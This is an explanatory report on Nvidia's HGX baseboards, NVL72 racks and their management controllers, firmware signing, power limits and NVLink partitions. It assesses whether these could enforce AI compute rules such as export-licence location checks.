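# Nvidia's HGX baseboards and rack-scale systems as enforcement points for AI compute rules

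## What are HGX boards, NVL72 racks and enforcement points?

An HGX baseboard is an assembled Nvidia circuit board that carries several data-center GPUs, usually eight, and the switch chips that link them. GPUs are the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Nvidia sells the board to server makers, who build the rest of the machine around it. The NVL72 is a larger Nvidia design in which 72 GPUs in one rack work as a single system. Both products contain small management computers, separate from the processors that run customers' work, and Nvidia releases the software for some of these computers.

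Those management computers interest people who design compute rules, which govern who may use large amounts of AI computing power, where, and for what. US export controls on AI chips are the best-known example. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a weakness in these controls in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to learn who holds it. That would change if Nvidia could add a check to machines it has already sold. Whether it could depends on engineering and on which company holds which keys and passwords.

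### From a GPU module to a server

The smallest unit is the GPU module. In Nvidia's SXM format, the GPU and its memory sit on a small card that screws flat onto a larger board, called the baseboard. *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) describes the baseboard for Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs. Nvidia contributed the document to the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-center hardware. The baseboard holds eight modules with their heat sinks and four NVSwitch chips. The switches carry NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs, so the eight GPUs can exchange data without going through the server's main processor. The assembly measures about 55 by 42 centimetres, weighs about 32 kilograms and draws up to 6,860 watts. Nvidia's current product page lists the same arrangement of eight modules on one baseboard for the later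 Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations.

This board needs a main processor (CPU), a power supply, cooling and a case before it can run as a computer. Norton and Ober leave the chassis and cooling to the "adopter", in practice the server maker. Some server makers sell under their own brand (OEMs, such as Dell or Lenovo), and others build servers that another company sells under its brand (ODMs). The server maker also chooses the CPU and memory if the system uses ordinary x86 processors, but buyers of the Rubin board can now pair it with Nvidia's own Vera CPU instead. Norton and Ober wrote that most of the world's ODMs and OEMs built HGX systems and that hundreds of thousands were in production. The count is a vendor's, from a document meant to promote the format, but it indicates the scale.

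Nvidia's stated reasons for selling a finished board were technical and commercial, and unrelated to governance. When it launched HGX-2, an earlier version, The Next Platform quoted the company as saying that signalling, power and the number of GPUs had made such systems very hard to design, and that an integrated baseboard would "de-risk our partners" and get products to market sooner.

Nvidia also sells complete servers under the name DGX, for which it is both board supplier and server maker. Much of the public documentation on updating these boards covers DGX machines, but a procedure that Nvidia controls entirely on a DGX may involve another company on a Dell or Lenovo server.

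### The NVL72 rack

In an NVL72 the removable unit is a tray. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, sells a liquid-cooled compute tray for the GB300 version that is one rack unit (about 4.4 centimetres) high. It holds four Blackwell Ultra GPUs and two Nvidia Grace CPUs, so eighteen trays hold the rack's 72 GPUs. Separate switch trays hold the NVLink switches that connect the GPUs across the rack, and power shelves supply its electricity.

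Here Nvidia supplies the CPU as well as the GPUs, along with the switch trays' operating system and the basic design. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL*, Nvidia gave the rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, and customers can still choose their own management and network parts. Server makers such as Gigabyte and Lenovo sell the resulting racks. If they receive compute trays already assembled and tested (called L10 trays), they have little left to do beyond assembling the rack.

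### Controllers, firmware and signatures

Almost every data-center server contains a baseboard management controller, or BMC. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, defines BMCs as trusted components that work separately from the operating system and allow remote management "even when the system is shut down". Engineers call this out-of-band management, meaning that the administrator reaches the machine by a separate path that does not depend on the software customers run. The BMC for the whole server is called the *host BMC* and normally comes with the server maker's part of the machine. Its software may come from another company, such as AMI, an American firmware supplier that sells BMC software to server makers. AMI's *NVIDIA GPGPU Accelerator Pack* (2024) is an add-on that extends the host BMC's reach to the GPU board.

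The GPU board has a second controller of this kind, the HMC, which manages the board and runs firmware that Nvidia releases. Sources expand the initials differently. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), a security notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has "HGX Management Controller", while an Nvidia glossary has "Hardware Management Controller". The HMC is a replaceable card, and Lenovo's *Install the HMC card* explains how to fit a new one. Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, a guide to the DGX H100 and H200, places the host BMC in the motherboard tray with the CPUs, and the HMC in the GPU tray with the GPUs and NVSwitches.

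Compute trays in a rack have the same division between BMC and HMC. Lenovo gives separate steps for updating BMC and HMC firmware on its tray, and Nvidia publishes separate firmware files for the two. The rack also adds more controllers. Lenovo's *Management options* lists a host BMC on the compute tray, a BMC and an operating system on the switch tray, an operating system on the management switch, and a power management controller on the power shelf. The switch tray's BMC has its own network port because, Nvidia explains, some cloud providers require management traffic to be separate from other traffic.

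Nvidia has its own controller on the board, but that does not give it direct access to the server. On Dell machines with the Hopper board, Dell's *PowerEdge* support note tells administrators to install the board's firmware through iDRAC, Dell's host BMC. Someone with a login to iDRAC therefore has to send Nvidia's firmware package to the board.

Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device, the HMC's own program included. A device that requires *signed firmware* accepts a new version only if the file carries a valid digital signature: the vendor makes the signature with a secret key, and the device checks it with a matching public key. Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support*, a manual for the DGX B300, gives as its example a GPU-board file whose name ends in "prod-signed". (Redfish is the industry's standard interface for managing servers remotely.)

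The component that does the checking is a *root of trust*, and an attacker must not be able to alter it. Nvidia calls it internal if it sits inside the chip it protects and external if it sits next to the chip. A root of trust can also sign an *attestation*, which is a cryptographic statement of a device's identity and the firmware it runs. An attestation of this kind doesn't include the country the device is in, so a location rule needs further evidence.

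### Adding a rule to hardware already in use

CNAS uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for secure components in AI chips or related hardware that help carry out governance policies. Many proposals for such mechanisms need new chips, which would take years to have an effect. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes new security circuits, notes that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new accelerators take even longer to replace old ones. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) repeats an estimate that a way to count computations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

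A *retrofit* is a governance function added after the hardware has been sold or installed, most plausibly through a firmware update. It could arrive much sooner, but it can only work with what the machine already contains. For example, Nvidia's H100 GPUs already have performance counters that track operations and data transfers, and a retrofit could read them to estimate how much computing a customer has done. But Ansari judges this the weakest of three designs against a hostile user, because engineers built the counters for debugging and firmware interfaces can reach them.

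An *enforcement point* is any component at which someone can check whether a rule is being followed and detect or prevent a breach. Candidates include the GPU, the HMC, the host BMC, and a rack's switch trays and power shelves. Some components are much better suited to this than others. The server's operating system, for instance, is a poor choice because the operator (the company that runs the machine) can reinstall it.

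Suppose an American exporter ships an eight-GPU server, built around an HGX baseboard, to a data center in an approved country. The export licence requires the server to prove every 30 days which country it is in. If it fails to do so, its GPUs run slowly until it does. Such a condition is meant to address smuggling. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A monthly check would be much harder to satisfy with a staged installation.

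The example combines two of CNAS's proposals, location verification and offline licensing. In location verification, a chip answers a "ping" from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. In offline licensing, a chip needs an active licence to operate, and it slows down or turns off once it has used up the licence.

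The condition requires the hardware to do three separate jobs. Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by the same three jobs, calling them monitoring, verification and enforcement.

*Observing* means collecting the facts, such as the server's response times or its firmware version. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service does this with an agent on each server that reports the state of the server's GPUs to Nvidia's cloud. According to TechSpot, the software as first announced looked for overheating and mismatched drivers.

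*Proving* means convincing an outsider who does not trust the operator. A statement signed with a key locked inside the device might do that, but a log file will not, because the operator could have edited it.

*Restricting* means making the machine do less. A regulator could have the first two without restricting. A missed proof would then lead to a phone call or an inspection, and the GPUs would keep running at full speed in the meantime.

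Restriction looks like the least mature of the three. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals. Slowing a server down is already routine. Nvidia lists power capping among the DGX B300's management features, and AMI's add-on lets administrators cap power or disable individual devices. But the operator normally holds the administrator's password and can lift these limits, so a rule aimed at the operator needs a limit that the operator cannot lift.

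### Five kinds of control

To say that Nvidia "controls" the HMC could therefore mean several things, and it helps to split the word into five powers.

| Power | What its holder does | In the 30-day example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Programs the controller | Adds the timer and the slowdown to the HMC's firmware |
| Signing | Holds the key that makes the device accept the firmware | Signs the version that contains the timer |
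| Installing | Loads the firmware and restarts the machine | Logs in to the host BMC, uploads the file and cycles the power |
| Operating | Gives the controller its day-to-day commands | Requests the location proof, sets power limits, restarts the server |
| Withholding | Refuses something the operator needs | Denies a new licence, a security fix or a spare part after a missed deadline |

Different companies can hold these powers over the same machine, and one power is often of little use without another. Suppose Nvidia writes and signs firmware with the 30-day timer. The server in the example runs as before until someone installs that firmware, and even on a DGX H100, installing it requires the host BMC's network address, a user name and a password. An operator may have all three and still be unable to remove the timer once it is installed, because the board would reject a modified file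 without a valid signature. The operator would have a better chance of avoiding the timer by keeping the old firmware.

Withholding licences or firmware could narrow that gap. CNAS lists forcing users to keep their chips updated as one aim of offline licensing, because a customer who must return for a licence can be required to take new firmware with it. Nvidia already distributes DGX firmware through its own support portal, so it could at least cut off access there. That would hurt only operators who need the firmware, and a smuggler with working machines may need very little of it for a long time.

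Nvidia's move from modules to boards, and then to trays and racks, has clearly changed who designs the hardware. This integration does not necessarily mean that Nvidia also gained control of the passwords, or that the same company controls both the HMC and the host BMC. Which of the five powers has integration moved to Nvidia?

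## What can the controller on an HGX board do to its GPUs?

The HMC can report the state of the board's GPUs, relay signed statements about their firmware, and pass on commands that slow them down or load new software onto them. Administrators use these functions for maintenance. Nvidia's public manuals describe no location check or operating licence, so the 30-day rule would need new code, much of which would have to run on the GPU rather than on the HMC.

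### Which boards have an HMC

Nvidia's manuals confirm an HMC on the eight-GPU boards of three generations. In the Hopper generation, the HMC is in the GPU tray of the DGX H100 and H200, which is the part of a DGX that contains the HGX board. For Blackwell, the DGX B200 firmware guide (Nvidia, 2025) lists an HMC version among the tray's components, and the name of the firmware file also covers the B100 board. For Blackwell Ultra, the *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists an HMC version too.

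Boards in other companies' servers seem to follow the same pattern. The September 2026 setup guide for Cisco's server with eight B300 GPUs lists an "HGX BMC" alongside Cisco's own BMC. The HGX BMC is presumably the HMC under another name.

Some Nvidia platforms have no HMC. AMI's add-on for host BMCs supports both "HMC" and "Non-HMC" platforms, but its data sheet doesn't list which products fall under either label. None of these documents shows whether the older A100 board, the four-GPU H100 board or the new Rubin board has an HMC. An estimate of how many machines Nvidia could reach through the HMC should leave those boards out until better evidence appears.

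### From the management network to a GPU

An administrator can check how much power one GPU in a DGX B300 may use by sending a Redfish request over the data center's management network. Redfish gives each part of the machine an address, much like a web page's. A GET request reads what is at the address, a PATCH request changes a setting there, and a POST request starts an action such as a restart. The GPU's address is under the heading "HGX_Baseboard_0". In Nvidia's example, the reply shows that the GPU is drawing about 64 watts, its limit is 700 watts, and an administrator may set the limit anywhere from 200 to 1,000 watts.

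An administrator's request goes first to the host BMC, which checks the user name and password. On Cisco's server, both controllers share one network address, where the list of managers includes the Cisco BMC and the HGX BMC. Nvidia says its debugging tool also needs a host BMC login to collect logs from an HGX B200 board, and opens an encrypted tunnel through that controller. Neither procedure lets Nvidia, or anyone else without that login, reach the HMC.

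In the draft standard *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, Blocker, Bodner and colleagues set out common management rules for accelerators on behalf of their employers, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. They expect any board with several linked accelerators to have its own management controller, because such a board also contains switches and complicated wiring. The controller offers Redfish over a network connection for most tasks. A simpler set of wires carries the readings that other controllers need very often, such as the temperatures that determine fan speed.

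Redfish suits requests from people and their software. For messages between controllers and chips, the industry uses a more compact standard, PLDM (Platform Level Data Model), which has numbered types for different jobs:

- Type 0 lets a controller find out which management functions a device supports.
- Type 2 covers sensors, which report a value, and "effectors", which change something. A power cap is an effector.
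- Type 5 reads a device's firmware version and delivers new firmware to it.

A related standard, SPDM, handles attestation. Nvidia also has its own protocol, SMBPBI, which its reference design for B300 servers requires between the hardware and the BMC. A rule implemented only in the HMC would have to account for any commands that reach the GPUs by that path.

Public documents describe the last step, from the HMC to the chips, less fully, but a bug in Nvidia's list of fixes for the B300 shows part of how it works. When power returns, the HMC looks for the board's devices and creates an entry for each one that responds. An administrator's view of the board depends on these entries. In the B300 bug, a network adapter responded too slowly and the HMC created no entry for it, so the adapter's firmware version, temperature and power data were missing from Redfish.

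An administrator of the host BMC is not supposed to have administrator access to the HMC. NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a weakness in the eight-GPU Hopper board that could let a host BMC administrator gain that access and run code on the HMC. Nvidia treated this as a vulnerability, which implies that the boundary between the two is deliberate. Its B300 manual also states that the HMC does not support several restart and shutdown commands "for security reasons". In ordinary security this boundary is a second line of defence, but a compute rule would depend on it much more, because the operator the rule restrains is normally the host BMC's administrator.

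The HMC also seems to depend more on the server's power than the host BMC does. Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* explains that the Hopper board disappears by design from the host BMC's inventory whenever the server is off, and administrators have to switch the server on before they can update the board. A regulator could not use that inventory to find GPUs in a switched-off server.

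### Observing, proving and restricting

The documented functions divide fairly cleanly among the three jobs that the 30-day rule requires.

| Function | What it does | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists components and their firmware versions | Observes |
| Telemetry | Reports power, energy, temperature and health | Observes |
| Attestation | Returns a signed statement of a component's identity and firmware | Proves |
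| Power limit | Caps the watts available to the GPUs | Restricts |
| Reset | Restarts the server or switches it off | Restricts until someone switches it on again |
| Disabling a device | Takes a component out of use | Restricts |
| Firmware update | Replaces the software of the whole board | None by itself, but it can add any of the others |

This list covers only the functions described in public manuals, and server makers may well know of others. Nvidia's *Collateral References* mentions a separate specification for out-of-band management of the eight-GPU Hopper board, but gives only its number in NVOnline, Nvidia's portal for partners.

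Inventory and telemetry are the most developed functions. Cisco's example server returns 70 firmware entries, covering both its own parts and those of the HGX board, and Cisco suggests collecting sensor readings every 30 to 60 seconds to begin with. Nvidia's metrics for the B300 include each GPU's average power, its current limit and the total for the GPU board. Someone with these figures could easily tell an idle board from a busy one. But they are ordinary data, so they are no better as proof to an outsider than a log file.

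In the attestation procedure that Blocker and colleagues describe, the management controller requests a device's certificate, sends the device a challenge and requests "measurements", cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware. The device signs its reply. Their draft requires a new measurement each time, so that an old reply cannot pass for a current one. An outsider could in principle choose the challenge and let the operator's network carry the messages, since the operator could not alter the reply without invalidating the signature. The B300 board already supports part of this procedure. Nvidia's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* reports a fix for failed SPDM measurements on the board's network adapters. The GPUs can also attest, and Nvidia's location checking uses this.

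Power limits are the restricting function closest to the slowdown in the 30-day rule. An administrator can give the whole server a power budget and divide it among the components. Nvidia's template for a custom policy sets a maximum of 6,000 watts and gives the GPUs 70 percent of it, or 525 watts for each of eight GPUs. The lowest limit in the manual's example for a single GPU is 200 watts. A limit that low would slow most heavy work considerably, but the amount of computation per watt depends on the job, so a regulator could not calculate performance from the power cap alone. The controllers only pass on the limit, and the GPU's own power management has to enforce it.

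Resetting or disabling hardware is blunter than capping its power. The DGX manual's power commands apply to the whole server, and a server forced off stays off until it receives the command to start. AMI's software works on individual devices. The administrator can undo either action, as with a power cap.

### A firmware update, step by step

A retrofit would most likely arrive the same way as an ordinary bug fix. The procedure below is from Nvidia's guide for the DGX B200, with one step filled in from another Nvidia product.

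1. The administrator downloads the firmware package from Nvidia's support portal. The server does not fetch it automatically. The package is a single file in PLDM format with new software for the whole GPU tray.
2. She stops all work on the GPUs. Nvidia warns that a heavy load during the update can leave a component unusable.
3. She sends the file to the host BMC through Redfish and names the whole board, "HGX_0", as the target. The host BMC returns a task number, which she can use to follow progress.
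4. The controllers write the new firmware to staging memory, separate from the copy in use, by means of PLDM Type 5. The external root of trust then checks it. Nvidia describes this step for the NVLink switch tray of a GB200 rack. The HGX board uses the same package format and also has external roots of trust, so it probably works in much the same way.
5. She restarts the server with a cold reset, which cuts power to the main system and restores it. The new firmware for the GPUs, the switches and the HMC takes effect only then. New firmware for the root of trust itself needs more: someone has to disconnect all the power supplies, by hand or through a remotely controlled power strip.
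6. She reads the firmware versions again to confirm the result.

Machines with early B200 GPUs must go through the update procedure twice, because these GPUs store their firmware data in a format that the newest version cannot use. The administrator must install a transition package first. Updating the B300's GPU tray takes a total of 10 minutes and 13 seconds, according to Nvidia's July 2026 table, not counting the time to clear the machine of work. An administrator can also list many B200 servers in one configuration file and update them in parallel.

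One of the external roots of trust (ERoTs) on the HGX board is named "HGX_ERoT_BMC_0" in Redfish, which suggests that it checks the HMC's firmware. It checks only that the firmware is genuine and unaltered, so a version that added a 30-day timer would pass as easily as one that fixed a bug, if Nvidia had signed it.

According to the B200 guide, an administrator cannot update the GPU firmware by itself, because the tray accepts only a complete package. Lenovo describes a similar arrangement for its GB300 rack trays, where updating the HMC firmware also updates the processor and GPU firmware. Nvidia could therefore split a governance function between the HMC and the GPU and be fairly confident that both parts would arrive together.

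### Going back to an older version

Old firmware keeps its valid Nvidia signature after a newer version is released, so an operator who installs firmware with the timer could try to remove it by reinstalling last year's version. A rule would need rollback protection, meaning that the device rejects old firmware even when its signature is valid.

The documented protection against firmware downgrades is weak. According to Nvidia's B300 manual, the system installs a component's firmware only if it is newer than the existing version, but an administrator can turn off this check by setting the "ForceUpdate" field to true. The B200 guide has a chapter on forcing a downgrade. This makes sense for maintenance, since a new version sometimes causes trouble and the customer needs to go back to the old one.

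The root of trust could provide stronger protection by storing a minimum version number that can only increase and rejecting anything below it, regardless of the administrator's settings. The ForceUpdate option does not show whether such a minimum exists, because a device could allow ordinary downgrades and still block versions below the minimum. A regulator would want Nvidia to state in writing whether the ERoT on an HGX board can enforce a minimum version, because the answer matters a great deal for any retrofit.

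Nvidia's controllers keep firmware in two partitions and synchronise them through a "background copy". In the B200 procedure, the administrator confirms that this copy is complete before the cold reset. Once both partitions contain the new version, the operator can't revert to a spare copy of the old one on the board and needs the old firmware file, which any operator who has saved previous downloads will have.

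### What the HMC cannot find out by itself

The metrics that Nvidia documents for the B300 describe the hardware and not the work it does. If the HMC recorded all of them, the record would show, for example, that eight GPUs had run near their power limits for a month, but not whether they had trained a new model or answered customers' questions, whose model it was, or whether that customer had permission to use the machine. Patterns in the power readings might give some hints. Enforcing a rule about particular kinds of training would require information from the GPU or from the software that runs on it.

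Location is also hard to verify. The readings cover power, temperature and voltage, none of which identifies a country. The host BMC has a network address, but Cisco's guide shows that the administrator sets this address, the gateway and the name servers. An operator could therefore move the server abroad and keep the same settings. Reliable verification requires something outside the operator's control, such as the timed ping that CNAS proposes.

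The HMC is not ideal for a location test based on response time, because its reply would have to pass through the host BMC and the operator's management network, and any delay on the way looks like distance. The delay can't make a distant machine look close, so it doesn't directly help a smuggler, but it could make a machine in the approved country fail the test.

The HMC's date may also be unreliable. On Cisco's server, the administrator chooses the time servers and can set the BMC's clock by hand. If the HMC took its time from the host BMC, an operator could set the clock back every few weeks and the 30 days would never run out. The timer would need either a counter that the operator cannot reset or a signed timestamp from an outside source.

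### The 30-day rule on this hardware

Existing features could handle some parts of the rule. Inventory can identify the board, attestation can show that it has the firmware version with the timer, a power limit can slow the GPUs, and Redfish can carry messages in and out. The missing parts are the location test, the timer, the licence that Nvidia issues after a successful test, and a slowdown that the operator cannot lift.

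The simplest version would put all the new code in the HMC. The HMC would receive the location challenge, obtain a signed reply, store the new licence and count down the days. If no licence arrived in time, it would set every GPU to its lowest power limit. Nvidia would also have to run a service that issues licences. On another company's server, the host BMC might also need an update if it does not already pass on the new kind of message.

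An operator could attack this version by using his host BMC login to raise the power limit again, unless Nvidia removed that ability while the licence was missing. He could also try to stop the HMC from sending the command, since without it the GPUs would keep running at full speed. Current GPUs do not seem to depend on constant contact with the controllers. Nvidia's list of fixes for the DGX H100 includes a bug in which the HMC could stop being visible to the host BMC after the BMC restarted, and the entry does not mention GPUs stopping. This is thin evidence, but if the GPUs required contact, the entry would probably have described a more serious failure.

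In a more robust version, the GPU would run at reduced speed after every reset until its own firmware had verified a valid licence. The GPU would enforce the limit and the HMC would only relay messages, so blocking them would leave the operator with slow GPUs. However, a bug in the licence check or a long outage of Nvidia's licence service would also slow down honest customers' machines.

It also requires more of the GPU, whose firmware would have to verify a signature, keep reliable time and hold the GPU in the slow state even if the server's own software sends commands to end it. The manuals show that Nvidia can replace the GPU's firmware, but not that GPUs already in use have the protected storage and counters this would need. Nvidia's update tool has a command called "install_license", but its help text does not explain what the licence is for, so the name alone is weak evidence that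 the GPU could do this. The switch tray in a GB200 rack accepts "debug tokens", which an administrator can generate and install. These at least show that Nvidia has built a way to give a device a special authorisation after delivery.

Nvidia's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* describes an August 2026 package for the GPU tray that contains security updates. If the GPU can enforce the 30-day rule, an ordinary update like this one could also deliver the rule's code for both the HMC and the GPU. An operator who wanted only the security fixes would have no documented way to separate them from that code.

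## What further control does a whole rack give?

In an NVL72 rack, Nvidia's firmware packages cover the CPUs as well as the GPUs. Nvidia's software also runs the NVLink switches that connect the rack's 72 GPUs into one system, so a compute rule could limit how many GPUs work together over NVLink. That limit would be weaker than it looks, because the operator administers the switches, and GPUs without NVLink can still exchange data over an ordinary network.

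### Controllers and firmware in the rack

The rack has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, according to Nvidia's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025), a manual for "multi-node NVLink" systems. Each compute tray has a host BMC and an HMC, and each switch tray has a BMC, so the rack has 45 management controllers, not counting those in the power shelves. Each switch tray also has a small computer that runs NVOS, Nvidia's operating system for NVLink switches.

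The network cards run firmware too. Nvidia's example GB200 compute tray has four ConnectX-7 cards and two other network adapters, so a full rack of such trays would have 108 adapters. One type of adapter, the BlueField-3, has its own operating system.

Nvidia's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* lists ten files for the racks that Nvidia sells under its DGX name. Nvidia warns that these packages differ from those for its reference design, so the list doesn't show exactly what customers of other server makers receive. Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware* shows part of what Lenovo's customers receive.

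| Part of the rack | Files for Nvidia's DGX racks | Racks from Lenovo and other makers |
|---|---|---|
| Host BMC | One Nvidia bundle | A separate BMC file; Lenovo does not name its author |
| HMC, GPUs and CPUs | One Nvidia bundle | One HMC file, which also updates the processors and GPUs |
| Network cards | Two files, one for each type of card | Separate files for each type of card |
| Switch tray | Four files: NVOS, BMC, BIOS and programmable logic | The manufacturer supplies new versions of NVOS |
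| Power shelf | Two files: power supplies and controller | The shelf's controller has its own update function |
| Drives | None listed | Separate files for each type of drive |

Nvidia distributes all ten files in the DGX list but may not have written them all. The power shelf files, for example, could contain another company's code. There is much less doubt about the HMC bundle, because it contains firmware for Nvidia's own chips. On a GB200 tray, this single 114-megabyte file covers the HMC, four GPUs, two Grace CPUs, some programmable chips and the roots of trust that check them.

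The rack's important addition is Nvidia's own CPUs. In an x86 server with an HGX board, another company makes the CPU, and its firmware is outside Nvidia's GPU package. In the rack, Nvidia could put part of a rule into the CPU firmware and deliver it in the same file as the GPU and HMC parts. An operator who avoided the check in the GPUs might still face another when the tray started.

In Lenovo's procedure, an HMC update covers only part of a tray. The administrator updates the network cards and drives through the tray's operating system, using a different command for each kind of device. Switch trays get their software another way. They leave the factory with NVOS installed, and Nvidia refers customers to their manufacturer for the latest version and upgrade instructions. Nvidia writes NVOS, but the server maker may control when customers get a new version and what advice comes with it.

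### How software sets up the NVLink fabric

The switches and cables that carry NVLink traffic are together called the fabric. They do not work as soon as someone plugs them in. Software first has to discover the GPUs, calculate routes between them and write those routes into the switches. In an NVL72 rack, three programs share the job:

- The subnet manager finds every GPU and switch port, gives each port an address and fills in the switches' forwarding tables.
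- The fabric manager works with the GPU driver on each compute tray to initialise the GPUs and match their ports to the routes.
- IMEX, a service in each compute tray's operating system, lets a program on one tray use the memory of a GPU in another.

The first two are part of the NMX-Controller, an application inside NVOS. The controller runs on one switch tray, the "leader", which is normally the first in the rack. According to Nvidia, once an administrator has started the controller, NVOS restarts it after every reboot, and upgrading NVOS also upgrades the controller.

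At first, all 72 GPUs belong to one *default partition*. Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management* defines a partition as a subset of GPUs within a hardware isolation boundary. GPUs can reach each other over NVLink only if they are in the same partition. Cloud companies use partitions to separate customers who share a rack.

Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* describes how to split a rack in two. The administrator logs in to the leader switch, deletes the default partition, creates two empty ones and assigns each of the 72 GPUs to one of them. The GPUs register the change only after a reset. The example produces two groups of 36, but an administrator can choose any set of trays. Nvidia advises operators to pause customers' work first.

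The administrator can define a partition by the GPUs' identifiers or by their positions in the rack. According to Nvidia's *NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation*, nobody can change this choice after the partition is created. The choice would matter for a rule because a partition defined by position presumably accepts any GPU placed in that slot, while one defined by identifier would exclude a replacement until an administrator added it.

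### What GPUs can do without the fabric

The clearest evidence about GPUs without a working fabric comes from eight-GPU servers. Nvidia (2019) first published its Fabric Manager guide for these servers, and later editions cover Hopper and Blackwell boards. Fabric Manager runs in the operating system of these servers. If it finds a failed switch on a Hopper board at start-up, it leaves the system uninitialised, and every program that uses CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU computing, fails to launch.

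DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, says in its help page *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* that multi-GPU work does not start on its servers with eight H100 GPUs unless Fabric Manager is running. Missing fabric software can therefore stop that work altogether instead of just slowing communication. But the operator can install Fabric Manager from Nvidia's public software repository, start it and stop it, so the software doesn't give Nvidia control over a running server.

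The rack may behave similarly, since its fabric manager also helps the driver to initialise the GPUs. It is unclear from Nvidia's rack manual whether a compute tray can run GPU programs with no switch trays present. According to the manual, a program needs IMEX only if it uses GPUs in more than one tray, so once the GPUs are ready, a four-GPU job can run within a single tray without it.

On virtualised eight-GPU servers, partitions already in use keep working after the virtual machine that runs Fabric Manager shuts down, because the switches retain their settings. If the rack's switches also retain their settings, withholding the fabric software from an operator would have no effect until the next reset or change of partition.

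### The fabric as an enforcement point

If Nvidia added the 30-day rule to NVOS, the software would allow a partition of 72 GPUs while the rack had a valid licence. After a missed deadline, it would limit each partition to eight GPUs. Nvidia's manuals describe partitions but no such licence, so Nvidia would have to write new code for this.

This design has some advantages over a rule in the HMC. One leader switch controls the partitions for the whole rack, whereas a rule in the HMC would need to work on 18 trays. Nvidia also requires administrators to update the switch chips' firmware through NVOS, to keep the two compatible, so a rule could have parts in both. The switch tray's BMC can produce attestations from the roots of trust in the tray. A regulator could use these to check which firmware the tray was running, although they might not cover NVOS itself.

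The first difficulty would be that the operator can log in to the switch and change its partitions. He can also factory-reset the controller to its default state, which would erase any limit stored as an ordinary setting. NVOS would therefore have to treat the small partition as the default and require a licence for anything larger, and the switch would have to reject any altered copy of NVOS.

A more basic problem is that two trays in different NVLink partitions can still communicate through their network cards. Nvidia states that the partitions do not isolate other networks or storage. Programs may need no changes to communicate this way, because Nvidia's communication libraries automatically find the fastest connection available, whether NVLink, InfiniBand (a fast network for computing clusters) or Ethernet.

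A rack restricted to partitions of eight GPUs would have NVLink groups of the same size as nine HGX servers. Hopper and Blackwell HGX boards cannot connect to a second board over NVLink, so a job on more than eight of these GPUs has to use another network between servers. The restricted rack's GPUs would calculate as fast as before, but jobs that depend on frequent exchanges among many GPUs would run slower. In the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, NVLink gives each GPU 3.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so the loss could be considerable for some work.

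A fabric limit would therefore penalise an operator without capping the size of a training run. That might be enough to make an honest operator complete an overdue location check. It would do little against someone who wanted to train a prohibited model and could wait longer for the result. To separate the trays completely, Nvidia would also have to restrict the network cards, but the operator could try to install another company's cards.

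Partitions already work as an enforcement point between a cloud company and its customers. Nvidia's *NVLink Partitioning*, part of the documentation for its infrastructure software, describes a setup in which the operator configures the controllers and tenants manage partitions. If the operator managed the partitions itself, it could limit a tenant to eight GPUs on the NVLink fabric, provided the tenant had no login to the switch. The 30-day rule needs the same arrangement one level higher, so that the operator cannot lift the limit.

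The fabric could also help verify the GPUs' location. The leader switch lists the identifier and position of every healthy GPU in a partition. In the Vera Rubin rack, the GPUs connect through 5,000 copper cables totalling just over two miles, or about 65 centimetres each, so GPUs on the same NVLink fabric must be very close together. If a GPU could sign a statement identifying its neighbours, a successful location check on one would place the other 71 in the same rack. Nvidia's manuals do not describe such a statement. The inference would also be less exact in Nvidia's planned 576-GPU system, which joins eight racks into one NVLink domain and uses some optical links.

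### Mission Control and rack power

Mission Control is Nvidia's software for running a group of racks. Its administration guide covers job scheduling, monitoring, leak detection and the recovery of failed jobs and hardware. Mission Control also has two sets of tools for managing power, Power Reservation Steering and Workload Power Profile Solution.

Base Command Manager, the part most relevant to a compute rule, runs on a "head node" in the data center. From there, an administrator can read the firmware versions of a whole rack, send a new package to a range of trays with one command, and switch all of them on or off. Activating new firmware requires a deeper power cycle, in which a tray briefly loses its standby power, but the administrator can trigger this remotely too. An operator willing to install a governance update could therefore do so across many racks without visiting each one.

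Nvidia supplies this software, but the operator's staff run it. They enter the user name and password for the trays' BMCs, copy the firmware files to the head node and start the update. These procedures don't give Nvidia its own login. Of the five powers, Mission Control mostly makes *installing* and *operating* easier for the company that already holds them.

Nvidia could withhold the software licence that the built-in firmware updater requires, but the effect would be small. The same guide directs customers without this licence to a separate update tool, which can update several systems at once, including compute and switch trays together (Nvidia, 2025). Administrators can also update a switch tray from within NVOS.

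Power control works in much the same way. According to Nvidia, the Vera Rubin rack can move power between CPUs, GPUs and switch trays as needed. Capacitors in the rack absorb sudden changes in demand. A data center can also allot each rack less than its maximum power and adjust the amount to suit the work. Nvidia claims that this could let a data center fit up to 30 percent more GPUs into the same power budget.

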